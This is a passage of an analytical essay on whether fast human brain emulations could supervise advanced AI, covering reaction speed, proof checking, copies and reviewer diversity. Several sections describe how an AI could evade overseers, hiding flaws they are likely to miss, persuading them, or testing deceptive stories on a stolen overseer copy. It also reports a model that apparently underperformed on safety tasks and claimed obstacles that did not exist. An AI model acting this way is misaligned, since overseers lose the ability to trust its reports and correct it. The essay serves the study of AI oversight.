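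Emulations would also inherit human errors of judgement. Sotala reports that people tend to imagine non-human minds as human ones, even when explicitly told not to, and this habit could make it harder for emulations to predict an AI. People also tend to replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. For example, when asked how much a company will grow in five years, they may answer how fast it has been growing. Deliberate thought can correct that mistake, and emulations would have plenty of time for it, but they would first have to suspect that they had made a mistake.

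AI developers can retrain or replace a system whenever they find a better method. Emulations may be harder to improve, particularly if uploading becomes possible before anyone fully understands the brain, as Sotala notes. *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a 2011 post on a futurist mailing list, likewise describes making emulations more intelligent as fairly slow compared with running them faster or in more copies.

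### AI and human experts at choosing experiments

AI already outperforms human experts at one part of research judgement. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models and people choose experiments and learn from the results. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The person or model described each experiment in words, and a separate AI coding agent, the same for everyone, ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time within 120 hours overall.

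Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read up on their topic beforehand. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard. The main measure was how much chip time a model needed to reach a given score. If the best expert used 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model used 20, the model had a multiplier of 2.

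Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. The quality of their final results relative to the expert standard, regardless of chip time, has grown more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months.

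An emulation of one of these experts would be no better than the original at deciding what to try next, and running it faster would not give it more chip time. A faster emulation might still close part of the gap. Only the 120-hour limit restricted how much the models could think, and Opus 5.5 could probably do more thinking in that time than a person could. Some of its lead may therefore come from speed, which an emulation could match.

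The problems also suited AI in some ways, because each came with a clear score and quick feedback, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. They did not test the ability to choose which problems are worth solving. They found no submission, by a model or a person, that contained a component new to the research literature, so the models' lead is in selecting and adapting known methods.

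The best human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation. This human strength matters for oversight because an overseer has to make the same kind of judgement when deciding whether an odd result is a warning or an accident.

People are also still better than AI models at judging research plans in AI safety. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two research proposals in 92 pairs and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert. The standard is expert opinion, which may be wrong, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn scored actual results. Still, the comparison suggests that an emulated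 safety researcher, if one existed now, would contribute more than speed.

Such human advantages would have to last until emulations exist. A baseline emulation made decades from now would reason roughly as well as today's experts. AI, by contrast, took little more than three years to go from far below the best experts to above them at choosing experiments.

### How much quality extra time can buy

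Let q_i(t) be the quality of the result that mind i reaches after t units of subjective time. An emulation can make up for a lower quality of intelligence if there is some factor m for which

q_em(m × t) = q_AI(t).

If m is 10, the emulation needs ten subjective days to do what the AI does in one. To finish at the same time, it would have to run ten times as fast as the AI, but it would probably run slower. If the emulation's results stop improving before they reach the AI's level, as with Vinge's dog, no value of m satisfies the equation and extra time does not help.

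For most abilities, nobody has measured m. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the forms of superintelligence, points out that it isn't obvious what multiplying the quality of a mind by some factor would mean. Jaffe and Sherburn's multiplier gives this a meaning for one skill by expressing better judgement as the chip time it saves.

Their results suggest that weaker researchers gain less from additional time. The best experts matched the final score of OpenAI's o1 with about 7% of the chip time it used. Older models such as o1 often barely improved on their first solution and spent the remaining hours adjusting its settings. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the thirtieth hour, compared with 43% for the newer Fable 5.1. A researcher can therefore run out of good ideas well before the time is up, though these comparisons are between AI models and don't show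 where human experts would level off.

More thinking between experiments seems to help somewhat. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, until it had either written 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) or received the result. It became 1.38 times as efficient with chip time but cost 53% more to run. At face value, the extra thinking made up for the gap between Opus 5.0 and the next model, Opus 5.5, since their performance was statistically indistinguishable. However, the confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

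Closing a wider gap this way would cost far more. Jaffe and Sherburn equate the gain with 1.4 months of progress at the recent rate. If every further 1.4 months also cost 53% more, matching models a year newer would cost about 40 times as much, and a thousandfold increase in spending would make up for less than two years. The true cost could be quite different, since this estimate extrapolates from a single comparison and the recent rate may not last. Overseers would have to keep multiplying their thinking time just to stay level with an improving AI.

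Extra reasoning also improved judgement in Baig and colleagues' test. Fable 5 agreed with the human researchers 48% of the time when it reasoned briefly, about the same as guessing, and 60% when it reasoned as long as it could, which was still well below the human experts.

Human minds may also use long stretches of time badly. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers a room from a Japanese cartoon in which a year passes during each day outside. Researchers shut in the room would have nobody to point out their mistakes, so they could easily waste months on an approach that doesn't work or reinvent a standard result from another field. The essay argues that emulations would avoid much of this because they could look things up and write to people outside, although replies would seem slow. They also would not age, so one emulation could earn a dozen doctorates. That much knowledge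 would be valuable in an overseer, but the emulation would still have the working memory it started with.

Such a mind may not be able to keep learning indefinitely. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of the 1993 essay, Vinge predicts that a mind whose capacity never grows would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would reach that age in a few calendar years. Its operator could restore an earlier copy, but that copy would lack whatever the emulation had since learned about the AI.

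### Why a smaller gap could still help

None of this refutes Bostrom's claim that a smaller difference between the AI and its controllers makes control easier. The claim applies even if emulations are less intelligent than the AI, as long as they are closer to it than biological humans are. Biological overseers of an advanced AI would be both slower and less intelligent. If emulated overseers matched the AI's speed and were only less intelligent, it could not rely on finishing a plan before anyone can react, and would have to deceive overseers who have time to examine what it is doing.

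People often control others who understand the work better than they do. A bank's risk officers may know less than its traders about an investment, but they can ask questions, set limits and freeze an account when the answers don't make sense. This works partly because the traders can't complete a thousand deals between one question and the next. Emulated overseers could run fast enough to question an AI before it has taken too many actions. The extra time to think would also improve their work somewhat, at least on problems they can break into steps.

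Developers could also choose to emulate the most able people. Bostrom writes that if the emulations were somewhat smarter than ordinary people, or at least came from the most able of them, the benefits would resemble those of enhancing human intelligence. Emulating such people would offer more than hiring them, because there are few of them and their emulations would work at high speed.

Bostrom nevertheless calls the argument from a smaller difference "not too weighty", because the gap between emulations and AI could still be wide. He is right to be cautious, since narrowing the gap could help too little to matter.

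### When the remaining gap is enough to defeat supervision

To stop a harmful action, overseers have to examine it in time and recognise that it is harmful. Let p_t be the probability that they examine it in time, and p_r the probability that they then recognise the harm. The probability that they stop it is

p_t × p_r.

Suppose replacing biological overseers with emulated ones raises p_t from 2% to 90%. The table shows the effect for two made-up values of p_r.

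| Chance of recognising the harm | Harmful actions that biological overseers stop | Harmful actions that emulated overseers stop |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.9% |

Emulated overseers do 45 times better in both rows, so Bostrom's comparative claim holds. But in the second row, more than 99% of harmful actions still get through. The reply fails when p_r is close to zero and more review time can't raise it because the harm lies in something the overseers can't understand.

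A capable AI trying to evade its overseers could deliberately lower p_r. Overseers might recognise 90% of the hidden flaws in a test, but that result would only measure how well they recognise typical flaws. An AI that understood human reasoning well enough to predict which flaws they miss could use only those. The bank's overseers might then approve every change, even if they reviewed each one carefully and on time.

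Overseers could protect themselves by blocking any action they don't understand. Thinking faster would make this rule much more practical, since they could review each action before it took effect without delaying the AI for days. But the rule would make an advanced AI less useful, because its best ideas might be the hardest to follow, and the bank would be under pressure to relax the rule. Overseers would also still approve code that looks simple to a human reader but does something else.

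## Which tasks of supervision need speed and which need intelligence

Extra subjective time would greatly help an overseer who has to react before an AI's action is complete or read everything the AI produces. It would make little difference to checking results against a clear standard, because simple programs already do most of that. Its value for judging work that has no clear standard, foreseeing an unfamiliar plan, or resisting persuasion depends on what human minds can do when given more time to think.

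### Reacting before an action is complete

Suppose the AI at the bank takes one second to move money out of 200 accounts. A human watching a screen needs about a quarter of a second to react to even a simple signal, and could read two or three words in the time left. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that second as about 17 minutes. It could look through the list of accounts, compare it with the AI's instructions and block the transfers if the two don't match.

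More generally, if an overseer needs T subjective seconds to understand an action and runs at s times human speed, it can step in only if the action lasts at least

T / s

calendar seconds. Suppose a change to the bank's software takes 40 hours to understand. The bank would have to hold the change back for a working week to let a biological programmer review it, but for only 144 seconds if the reviewer ran at 1,000 times human speed. Greater intelligence would also help, by reducing T. But however clever a biological overseer is, nerves and muscles still take a quarter of a second.

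Ordinary software can handle the simplest reactions. Banks, for example, already use it to decline suspicious card payments in a fraction of a second. Emulations would be most useful for supervising AI actions that happen quickly but take some thought to understand.

Some dangerous actions are slow enough for biological people to stop. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that an AI model broke into a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median run about 15 hours. Human security staff could respond in that time if they noticed the intrusion. Emulated staff at 1,000 times human speed would experience the fastest run as seven months, long enough to investigate even faint signs of trouble. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest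 cybersecurity simulation* reports AISI's point that a real attacker would have to avoid or outpace any security team watching. Emulations would be much harder to outpace than biological people, though they might be only somewhat harder to avoid.

### Reading everything an AI produces

AI can write far more than people can read. In 2026, Anthropic used its Claude AI to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result about whole numbers, into code that a computer can check. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, almost 14 lines a second.

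About 200 people, each reading one line every five seconds for eight hours a day, would be needed to keep up with Claude. One emulation with the same habits, running at 1,000 times human speed, could read almost five times as fast as Claude wrote and would finish the whole proof in a little over two calendar days.

For the emulation, though, those two days would be six years of reading code. A baseline emulation gets bored and forgets things as its original would, and by the last file it would remember little of the first. If two harmless-looking lines did damage only together, and the emulation read them three subjective years apart, it could easily miss the connection. Speed therefore lets the emulation get through all the code, but a mind with a larger working memory would get more out of each reading. Notes and search tools would make up part of the difference.

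Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has led a community effort to formalise the same theorem since 2024, could test the 13 million lines without reading them. He compiled the code himself and ran checks on it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

### Checking a result against a clear standard

A much more famous proof came out in the same form in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The work took about six weeks and produced some 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all of the arguments. The communities behind the proof-checking software still certified the proof as correct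 the day after it came out.

They could do this because the proof is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Part of Lean translates the author's shorthand into elementary logical steps. A much smaller part, called the kernel, then checks that each step follows the rules. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, a Spanish article on the proof, compares the kernel to an auditor who doesn't need to know a company's business to tell whether its accounts add up. One of the independent checkers accepted the entire proof in 28 minutes.

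Checking takes much less intelligence than discovery because the checker doesn't have to choose what to try. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and at each step the author could make any of 10 moves. There are 10^20 possible sequences, and it may take great insight to find one that works. Once the author has written it down, the checker has only 20 steps to examine. A more intelligent author can find longer and stranger proofs, which take longer to check, but no single step becomes harder to check, and the author can't get a false step accepted by making it clever.

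People still have to check that the proof is of the right statement. Xataka lists four questions that Buzzard had published a week earlier for any proof checked in Lean: is the statement correct, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Programs can do most of the work of answering the last three. The first requires people who understand the mathematics, but the Riemann hypothesis takes up only one line in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and Alpöge did not write that line. Experts therefore only had to understand that line to know what the other 17 million lines proved.

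The fourth question is serious. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem only a few lines long. Lean's developers have since fixed it, but an AI more intelligent than its overseers might find a bug they had missed. The best protection is to use several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The joint statement certifying the Riemann proof, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), adds that two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

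Human referees do much worse at this kind of work. According to Xataka, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 about the densest way to stack spheres, and twelve referees spent four years checking it before saying they were 99% certain it was correct. Emulated referees running at 1,000 times human speed could have finished in a day and a half, but they would probably have been just as unsure. Hales settled the matter with a computer-checked version of the proof, completed in 2014.

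Emulated overseers have little to add where a checkable standard exists, because biological people with a good checker can safely accept results from an AI far more intelligent than they are. Emulations could still help write and examine the standards, which takes human understanding and a lot of patience.

### Why most of an AI's conduct has no such standard

Some ordinary software can be mathematically proved correct. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that the code was correct for every input. Compression suits this treatment because the requirement that unpacking a compressed file must return the original is easy to state. As AI makes such proofs easier to produce, people will be able to check more of its work this way and will need fewer overseers who can follow the code.

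But a proof covers only what its statement mentions. The bank could require that its accounts always balance and that no payment leaves without the customer's authorisation, and a checker could enforce both rules. It would be much harder to write a rule that the AI must give honest advice, or that a redesign must leave the staff able to run the system without the AI. Such rules depend on what people understand and want, and on events outside the computer. To check them, a program would need a description of all that, and somebody would have to judge whether it was accurate.

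Even everyday requests leave a lot unstated. The blogger thezvi complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, but it shows how an AI can do excellent work on the wrong task, which a checker would approve if it met the written requirements.

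### Judging work that has no clear standard

Research plans are an example of work that people have to judge without a checker. Baig and colleagues built their test of this skill from 135 proposals for AI safety research, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores.

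In each of the test's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two at least two points apart. Scores from researchers outside that discussion favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, scored 60%, narrowly above chance. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none did clearly better than guessing.

AI has done much better at safety research whose results can be measured. Anthropic had AI agents try to reduce ten well-defined failures in AI models, such as a tendency to deceive, and scored the results on benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

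Baig and colleagues' result is less favorable to humans than the 77% suggests. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. Agreement rose to 68% when they had talked and felt strongly confident, and the final test included only the clearest cases. The models had no discussion stage, and when a reader pointed this out, Baig and colleagues accepted that the fairer comparison is with pairs of researchers after a discussion. Fable 5 reached 69% on proposals that answered different questions, so part of its deficit may come from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, which developers could correct.

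Emulated judges could spend much longer on each proposal. The researchers had about ten minutes for each one, including discussion. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would do ten minutes of work in 0.6 calendar seconds, and in ten calendar minutes it could study a proposal for a subjective week.

Baig and colleagues' analysis of the discussions gives some idea of how much this would help. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time could fix most of these problems, which account for about a third of the disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work on future AI, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. Longer thought might settle some of those disagreements, but others would need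 experiments, which take calendar time and hardware however fast the researchers think. Greater intelligence might help more, because a better judge could draw more accurate conclusions from the same evidence.

The same difficulty arises when overseers have to decide whether an AI is doing its best. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI researchers noticed that the model was abandoning working solutions on safety tasks and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI's automated monitors had not flagged this as misalignment. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on AI capabilities, and graded its work against a hidden list of requirements. The model met about 10% of the requirements in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. An OpenAI researcher said there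 was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

An overseer who saw only one of these jobs would have struggled to tell poor effort from a hard problem. OpenAI measured the difference by comparing many jobs against a fixed list, which replaced judgement with checking. Emulations would have time to build many more such comparisons. They could also attempt some of the work themselves, if it was within human ability, to see whether a reported obstacle was real.

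### Foreseeing an unfamiliar plan

Foreseeing a harmful plan is safer than waiting until the AI acts on it, but may require an idea that none of the overseers has had. AISI spent five months building its simulated network and, unlike in its earlier tests, did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Engadget reports that the institute expected no model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra found its own way in on all 12 attempts. Mathur adds that a setup error had given the model more access than the designers intended, though no login credentials. The prediction might therefore have held for longer on a correctly configured network, but the designers had not foreseen the setup error either.

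Emulated designers at 1,000 times human speed could have done five months' work in less than four hours, then spent the rest of the month looking for ways into their own network. Whether they would have found the AI's route depends on how likely they were to think of it. Let h be the probability that an overseer thinks of a plan on any given subjective day. After t calendar days at s times human speed, the chance that the overseer has thought of it is

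1 − (1 − h)^(s × t).

If h is one in 10,000, a human has a 0.3% chance of foreseeing the plan within 30 days, and an emulation at 1,000 times human speed has a 95% chance. If h is one in a billion, the emulation's chance is only 0.003%. The formula overstates the emulation's chances, because it treats each day as an independent attempt, whereas people tend to return to the same ideas.

Nobody knows how small h would be for an advanced AI's plans. Experts' surprise at recent mathematics by AI suggests that it could be very small for some. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, says he never thought he would see that proved in his lifetime, and calls the full proof "several orders of magnitude more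 shocking". Keating was surprised that the proofs came so soon, which is different from being unable to think of them. Still, people who don't expect an AI to be able to do something have little reason to prepare for how it might do it.

An overseer's intelligence therefore matters most for foresight. Extra time helps only in finding plans that a human would eventually think of, though there may be many of those.

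### Resisting persuasion

An AI could also get its way by convincing its overseers to approve what it wants. In a simple case, GPT-6 Astra reported obstacles that didn't exist. An overseer who believed the reports would have excused the unfinished work, whether or not the model meant to mislead anyone. More time would help a great deal here, because biological overseers with a queue of reports may have to take most of them on trust, while a fast emulation could check the files.

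Time is less useful against an argument whose claims nobody can check. An emulation could avoid being rushed by thinking for a subjective month before replying, but if it could not find the flaw in the argument, it might spend the month becoming more convinced. Speed also increases an emulation's exposure to the AI. If it spent one calendar day talking with the AI at 1,000 times human speed, it would experience almost three years of conversation. Few people could be sure of keeping their opinions after three years with a very intelligent companion who wanted to change them.

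Presentation can sway a judge even when the argument stays the same. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed some AI models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. They didn't run the same test on people, but human judges have their own weaknesses, and an AI trained on human writing has plenty of material about them to learn from.

Some protection requires neither speed nor intelligence. A bank clerk who never opens the vault without a second signature doesn't have to work out what is wrong with a stranger's story. An emulation could be just as firm about a few important decisions, which is a reason to scan people who keep to rules under pressure. But many supervisory decisions are too varied for a fixed rule, and in those cases an argument that persuaded one emulation would probably persuade its copies too.

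## What copies and teams add to one fast mind

A bank with one good emulated auditor could run a thousand copies at once. The copies could divide the work, check each other's findings and return to a saved state after each job. They would add a lot of labour and consistency to a single fast emulation but much less insight, because copies of one person tend to overlook the same things.

### Training one person and copying the result

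Organisations today have to train every employee separately. If an operator trained one emulation for ten subjective years to audit an AI's code and then copied that emulation a million times, the training would average about five subjective minutes per copy. At 1,000 times human speed, the training would take less than four calendar days.

The operator could also compare many kinds of training. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes teaching thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. Schools can't easily separate the effect of a teaching method from the ability of the students, but copies begin as the same person, so comparing them is a much fairer test of the method. The bank could give every trainee a test program with the same planted flaws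 and keep the copy that found the most. It would then need to repeat the test with new flaws, because luck probably contributed to the top score among a thousand trainees.

Copies could also specialise. In *The Duplicator*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, copies of the biochemist Jennifer Doudna work in physics, chemistry and computer science as well as biology, and collaborate. But Hanson points out in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman's paper, that there may be no easy way to merge such copies back into one mind. Without one, the specialists would have to share knowledge through meetings and reports, as biological people do.

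This limits how well copies can divide a job. A thousand copies could each read one portion of a program as long as Claude's Fermat proof and finish in a little over two working days, while one emulation would need six subjective years. But if two lines at random places in the program did damage only in combination, the chance that the same copy read both would be about one in a thousand. Covering every pair of portions would take 499,500 assignments, and covering every set of three would take 166 million. Copies who understood the whole program could skip most of these combinations, but none of them has read all of it.

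### Copies made for one task

Hanson uses "spur" for a copy that starts work at the beginning of a day and ends or retires at its end. He expects spurs to do most of the work in an economy of emulations, often on tasks that take a subjective hour. At 1,000 times human speed, such a task takes 3.6 seconds of real time.

Shulman proposes starting every short task from a state saved at peak productivity. For a longer job, the emulation would first learn the background, then the operator would save a new state and copy it for each part of the work. Shulman suggests this could multiply output severalfold, because the copies would never work while tired, bored or distracted. Hanson puts the saving from spurs at a factor of two or three. Either gain would come only once, while the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling by more than that every year.

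Short-lived copies, or spurs, could be more valuable as a protection against persuasion. A series of spurs would each talk to an AI for an hour, instead of one emulation talking to it for subjective years, and the AI would have to start again with each spur. However, each new spur would know nothing of the tricks the AI had tried on the previous ones. Somebody would have to brief it, and the AI might have influenced the briefing.

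Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes an institution in which some overseers stay on a job for a long time and build up knowledge. Others, who know less about the job and are reset more often, watch the experienced ones and can block a catastrophic decision. When the stakes are high, the institution starts several completely reset copies, briefs them differently and has them discuss what to do. The different briefings make it harder for one misleading account to determine the decision.

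Spurs could also inspect material that a person or company wants to keep secret. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed environment that holds two spurs and returns only one bit of information, such as yes or no. An AI company that refused to show its code to a regulator might show it to the regulator's spur inside a safe. The spur would report whether the code broke the rules and then end, so the regulator would learn nothing else about the code.

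### Testing the same person again and again

Since a restored emulation doesn't remember earlier trials, employers could test a candidate's honesty thousands of times. Repeating a test exactly might produce the same response each time, so they would vary details such as the size of a bribe, the wording of a threat, or how tired the candidate was.

Suppose the candidate refuses every bribe in 3,000 varied trials. By a standard statistical rule, the true failure rate in similar situations is probably below one in 1,000. That is much stronger evidence than any job interview provides. But if the bank deployed a million copies and each faced one such situation, a failure rate just under that limit would still produce almost 1,000 failures. The trials also reveal little about temptations the examiners didn't think to include.

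Shulman adds that examiners could observe the emulation's software directly during staged situations. Hanson expects emulations to accept tests in simulations they can't distinguish from reality. Any emulation in an unusual situation would then suspect a test and behave especially loyally. This would make overseers more reliable, but only while they thought someone might be watching.

Salamon imagined combining such tests with a tightly structured workplace. Operators would repeatedly test one person from the same starting point, then place copies in "very careful roles" within a system of uploads. One copy might only read code, another might only compare it with the AI's instructions, and neither could approve a change alone. Salamon compared this structure to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching them. She called it a dystopian picture of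 how a structure can make people's behaviour more predictable than the people themselves are. She thought emulations would allow much more of this kind of control than had ever been possible, but that moral objections might prevent it.

The objections are serious if emulations are conscious. Examiners would frighten or tempt the same person thousands of times, and operators would end enormous numbers of lives after an hour. *Imagining yourself as a digital person two sketches*, also on Cold Takes, addresses the worry that a temporary copy gets "a raw deal". Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of a spur as choosing not to remember part of their life. Shulman compares it to waking up with no memory of a night's drinking. He also cites a 2009 survey of philosophers on whether a traveller survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third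 thought or leaned towards thinking that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that the traveller dies. Given this split, people are unlikely to agree about deleting a million auditors.

Operators could instead retire the copies by running them slowly. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so a retired copy at a thousandth of human speed would cost a millionth as much as a working copy at 1,000 times human speed. But if a single job used a new copy every subjective hour, it would produce a million retirees in six weeks, and together they would cost as much to run as the working copy. A society that refused to delete or switch off copies would therefore be sparing in making copies for short tasks.

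### Why more copies stop helping

Suppose that 30% of the flaws in the bank's software lie in a blind spot that all copies of the auditor share. Each copy also misses half of the remaining flaws, but those misses are random, so another copy may catch them. With N copies, the share of flaws that everyone misses is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5^N.

One copy misses 65% of the flaws, two miss 47.5%, and ten miss about 30.1%. A million copies would still miss 30%. The first few copies are well worth having, but later ones catch almost nothing more. The formula also assumes that one copy's objection is enough to stop a change. If each copy wrongly objected to 2% of harmless changes, again at random, ten copies would hold up 18% of them, and someone would have to review those again.

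An emulation of a different person would have a different blind spot. The table shows what ten reviewers miss in two cases. In the first, different people's blind spots are unrelated. In the second, all humans share a third of each person's blind spot, which is 10% of all flaws.

| Ten reviewers | Missed if blind spots are unrelated | Missed if all humans share a third of them |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one person | 30.1% | 30.1% |
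| Five copies each of two people | 10.4% | 15.5% |
| One copy each of ten people | 1.3% | 10.7% |

Emulating a second person helps far more than adding any number of copies of the first. But even emulations of a thousand different people can't find a flaw that no human would recognise, which is the kind a much more intelligent AI would be most likely to hide.

These percentages are invented, but experiments show the same pattern. Nobody can copy a person yet, so as a rough substitute psychologists have asked one person the same question several times. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, tested a task that bank clerks do, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Their 113 participants judged the same 80 pairs three times and were right 81.8% of the time on the first attempt. Averaging one person's three answers raised accuracy to 84.0%, while averaging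 answers from three different people raised it to 88.5%.

Repeated judgments from one person add even less when that person is well trained. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, asked people to estimate how many asterisks had appeared on a screen. Twelve practice rounds with feedback made people much more accurate, but each person then gave nearly the same estimate every time. Averaging one person's estimates therefore no longer helped, though averaging across people still did. If a bank copied its best-trained auditor, the copies might be especially redundant.

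van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, measured the limit with 1.2 million guesses about the number of objects in a container at Dutch casinos. They treat each error as the sum of three parts: a bias common to everyone, a bias peculiar to the person, and random noise. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise. If the personal bias has variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², then an unlimited number of guesses from one person is worth as much as one guess each from

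1 + σ² / τ²

different people. The personal bias varied about twice as much as the noise, so the answer was only about 1.5 people. The common bias remained even in huge crowds. In 2015, the typical guess among more than 160,000 players was 86% too high.

An operator might get better judgements from copies by letting them diverge first. In the casino data, averaging two guesses from one person reduced the error by 16–18% when the person made them together and by about 30% when they were more than five weeks apart. But Carragher and Hancock found no clear benefit from leaving a week between attempts. Copies with years of separate training would differ more than one person does from week to week, but nobody knows whether they would differ as much as two strangers do.

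### Copies in agreement

Discussion among copies could give them unjustified confidence. The closest existing thing to a team of copied minds is a team of agents that all run the same AI model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič had such teams estimate quantities that nobody could look up. Teams of thirty typically had only 1.7% less error than a single agent, whereas agents with unbiased and independent errors would have had at least 74% less. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the disagreement within teams but left the shared error unchanged. An official could easily mistake a unanimous verdict from thirty emulated auditors for thirty independent pieces of evidence.

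Copies are also a weak defence against deception. Suppose a false story would convince one person in ten, and the bank requires five approvals. If five different people judge independently, all five will accept the story once in 100,000 times. Five copies in the same state, told the same story in the same way, would probably all accept it or all reject it, so it would succeed about one time in ten.

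An AI that stole a copy of an overseer would have a still greater advantage. Hanson expects emulations to work hard to prevent "mind theft", mainly because thieves could enslave or torture the copy or extract its secrets. A thief could also use the examiners' methods to test stories on the stolen copy, restoring it after each failure until a story worked. It could then use that story on every other copy at the bank.

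Different originals would make this harder, and teams of AI overseers may lack human diversity. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 AI models that answer questions about images had the statistical weight of fewer than three independent voters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them on different designs.

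AI overseers might therefore all miss the same flaws, and perhaps the same ones as the AI they were watching. Biological people could supply different judgements, but too slowly. Emulations of many different people would supply them at machine speed, which is the best reason to want a society of emulations rather than many copies of one emulation. The evidence is indirect, since these tests measured forecasts and answers to questions, and nobody in them was trying to hide anything.

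### Clans, teams and institutions

Hanson doubts that an unregulated market would produce much variety among emulations. In *The Age of Em*, all the copies of one original form a "clan", and most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Employers would select people who are smart, conscientious, agreeable and willing to work almost all the time. Hanson also expects emulations to flatter their bosses more and criticise them less than people do today. An institution that hired its overseers from this market would get able workers who have similar strengths and are reluctant to report bad news. It would do better to choose some originals who think differently or argue with their employers.

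The prospects are better within a workplace. Hanson predicts that teams will combine people of similar age who have different sources of information and styles of thinking. Each social setting would usually include only one member of a clan, because dealing with several copies of the same person complicates relationships. Such teams would be closer to the table's last row than to its first.

Members of a clan would trust each other more than family members or identical twins do. Hanson thinks that favouritism within clans would therefore be a worse problem than nepotism is today and could make expert opinion unreliable. An auditor might go easy on a copy of itself, or miss an error that it would have made too. An oversight body could bar clans from reviewing their own members' work, keep a record of each clan's mistakes and choose reviewers by lot. Hanson expects emulations to adopt practices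 like these because competition would reward efficient institutions.

He also expects wider use of prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen and the prices reflect their combined estimate. The bank could run one on whether an AI's proposed change would lose money within a year. The market would reward an emulation for acting on a doubt its colleagues dismissed, but the price can't account for a danger none of the traders has noticed.

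### Superorganisms

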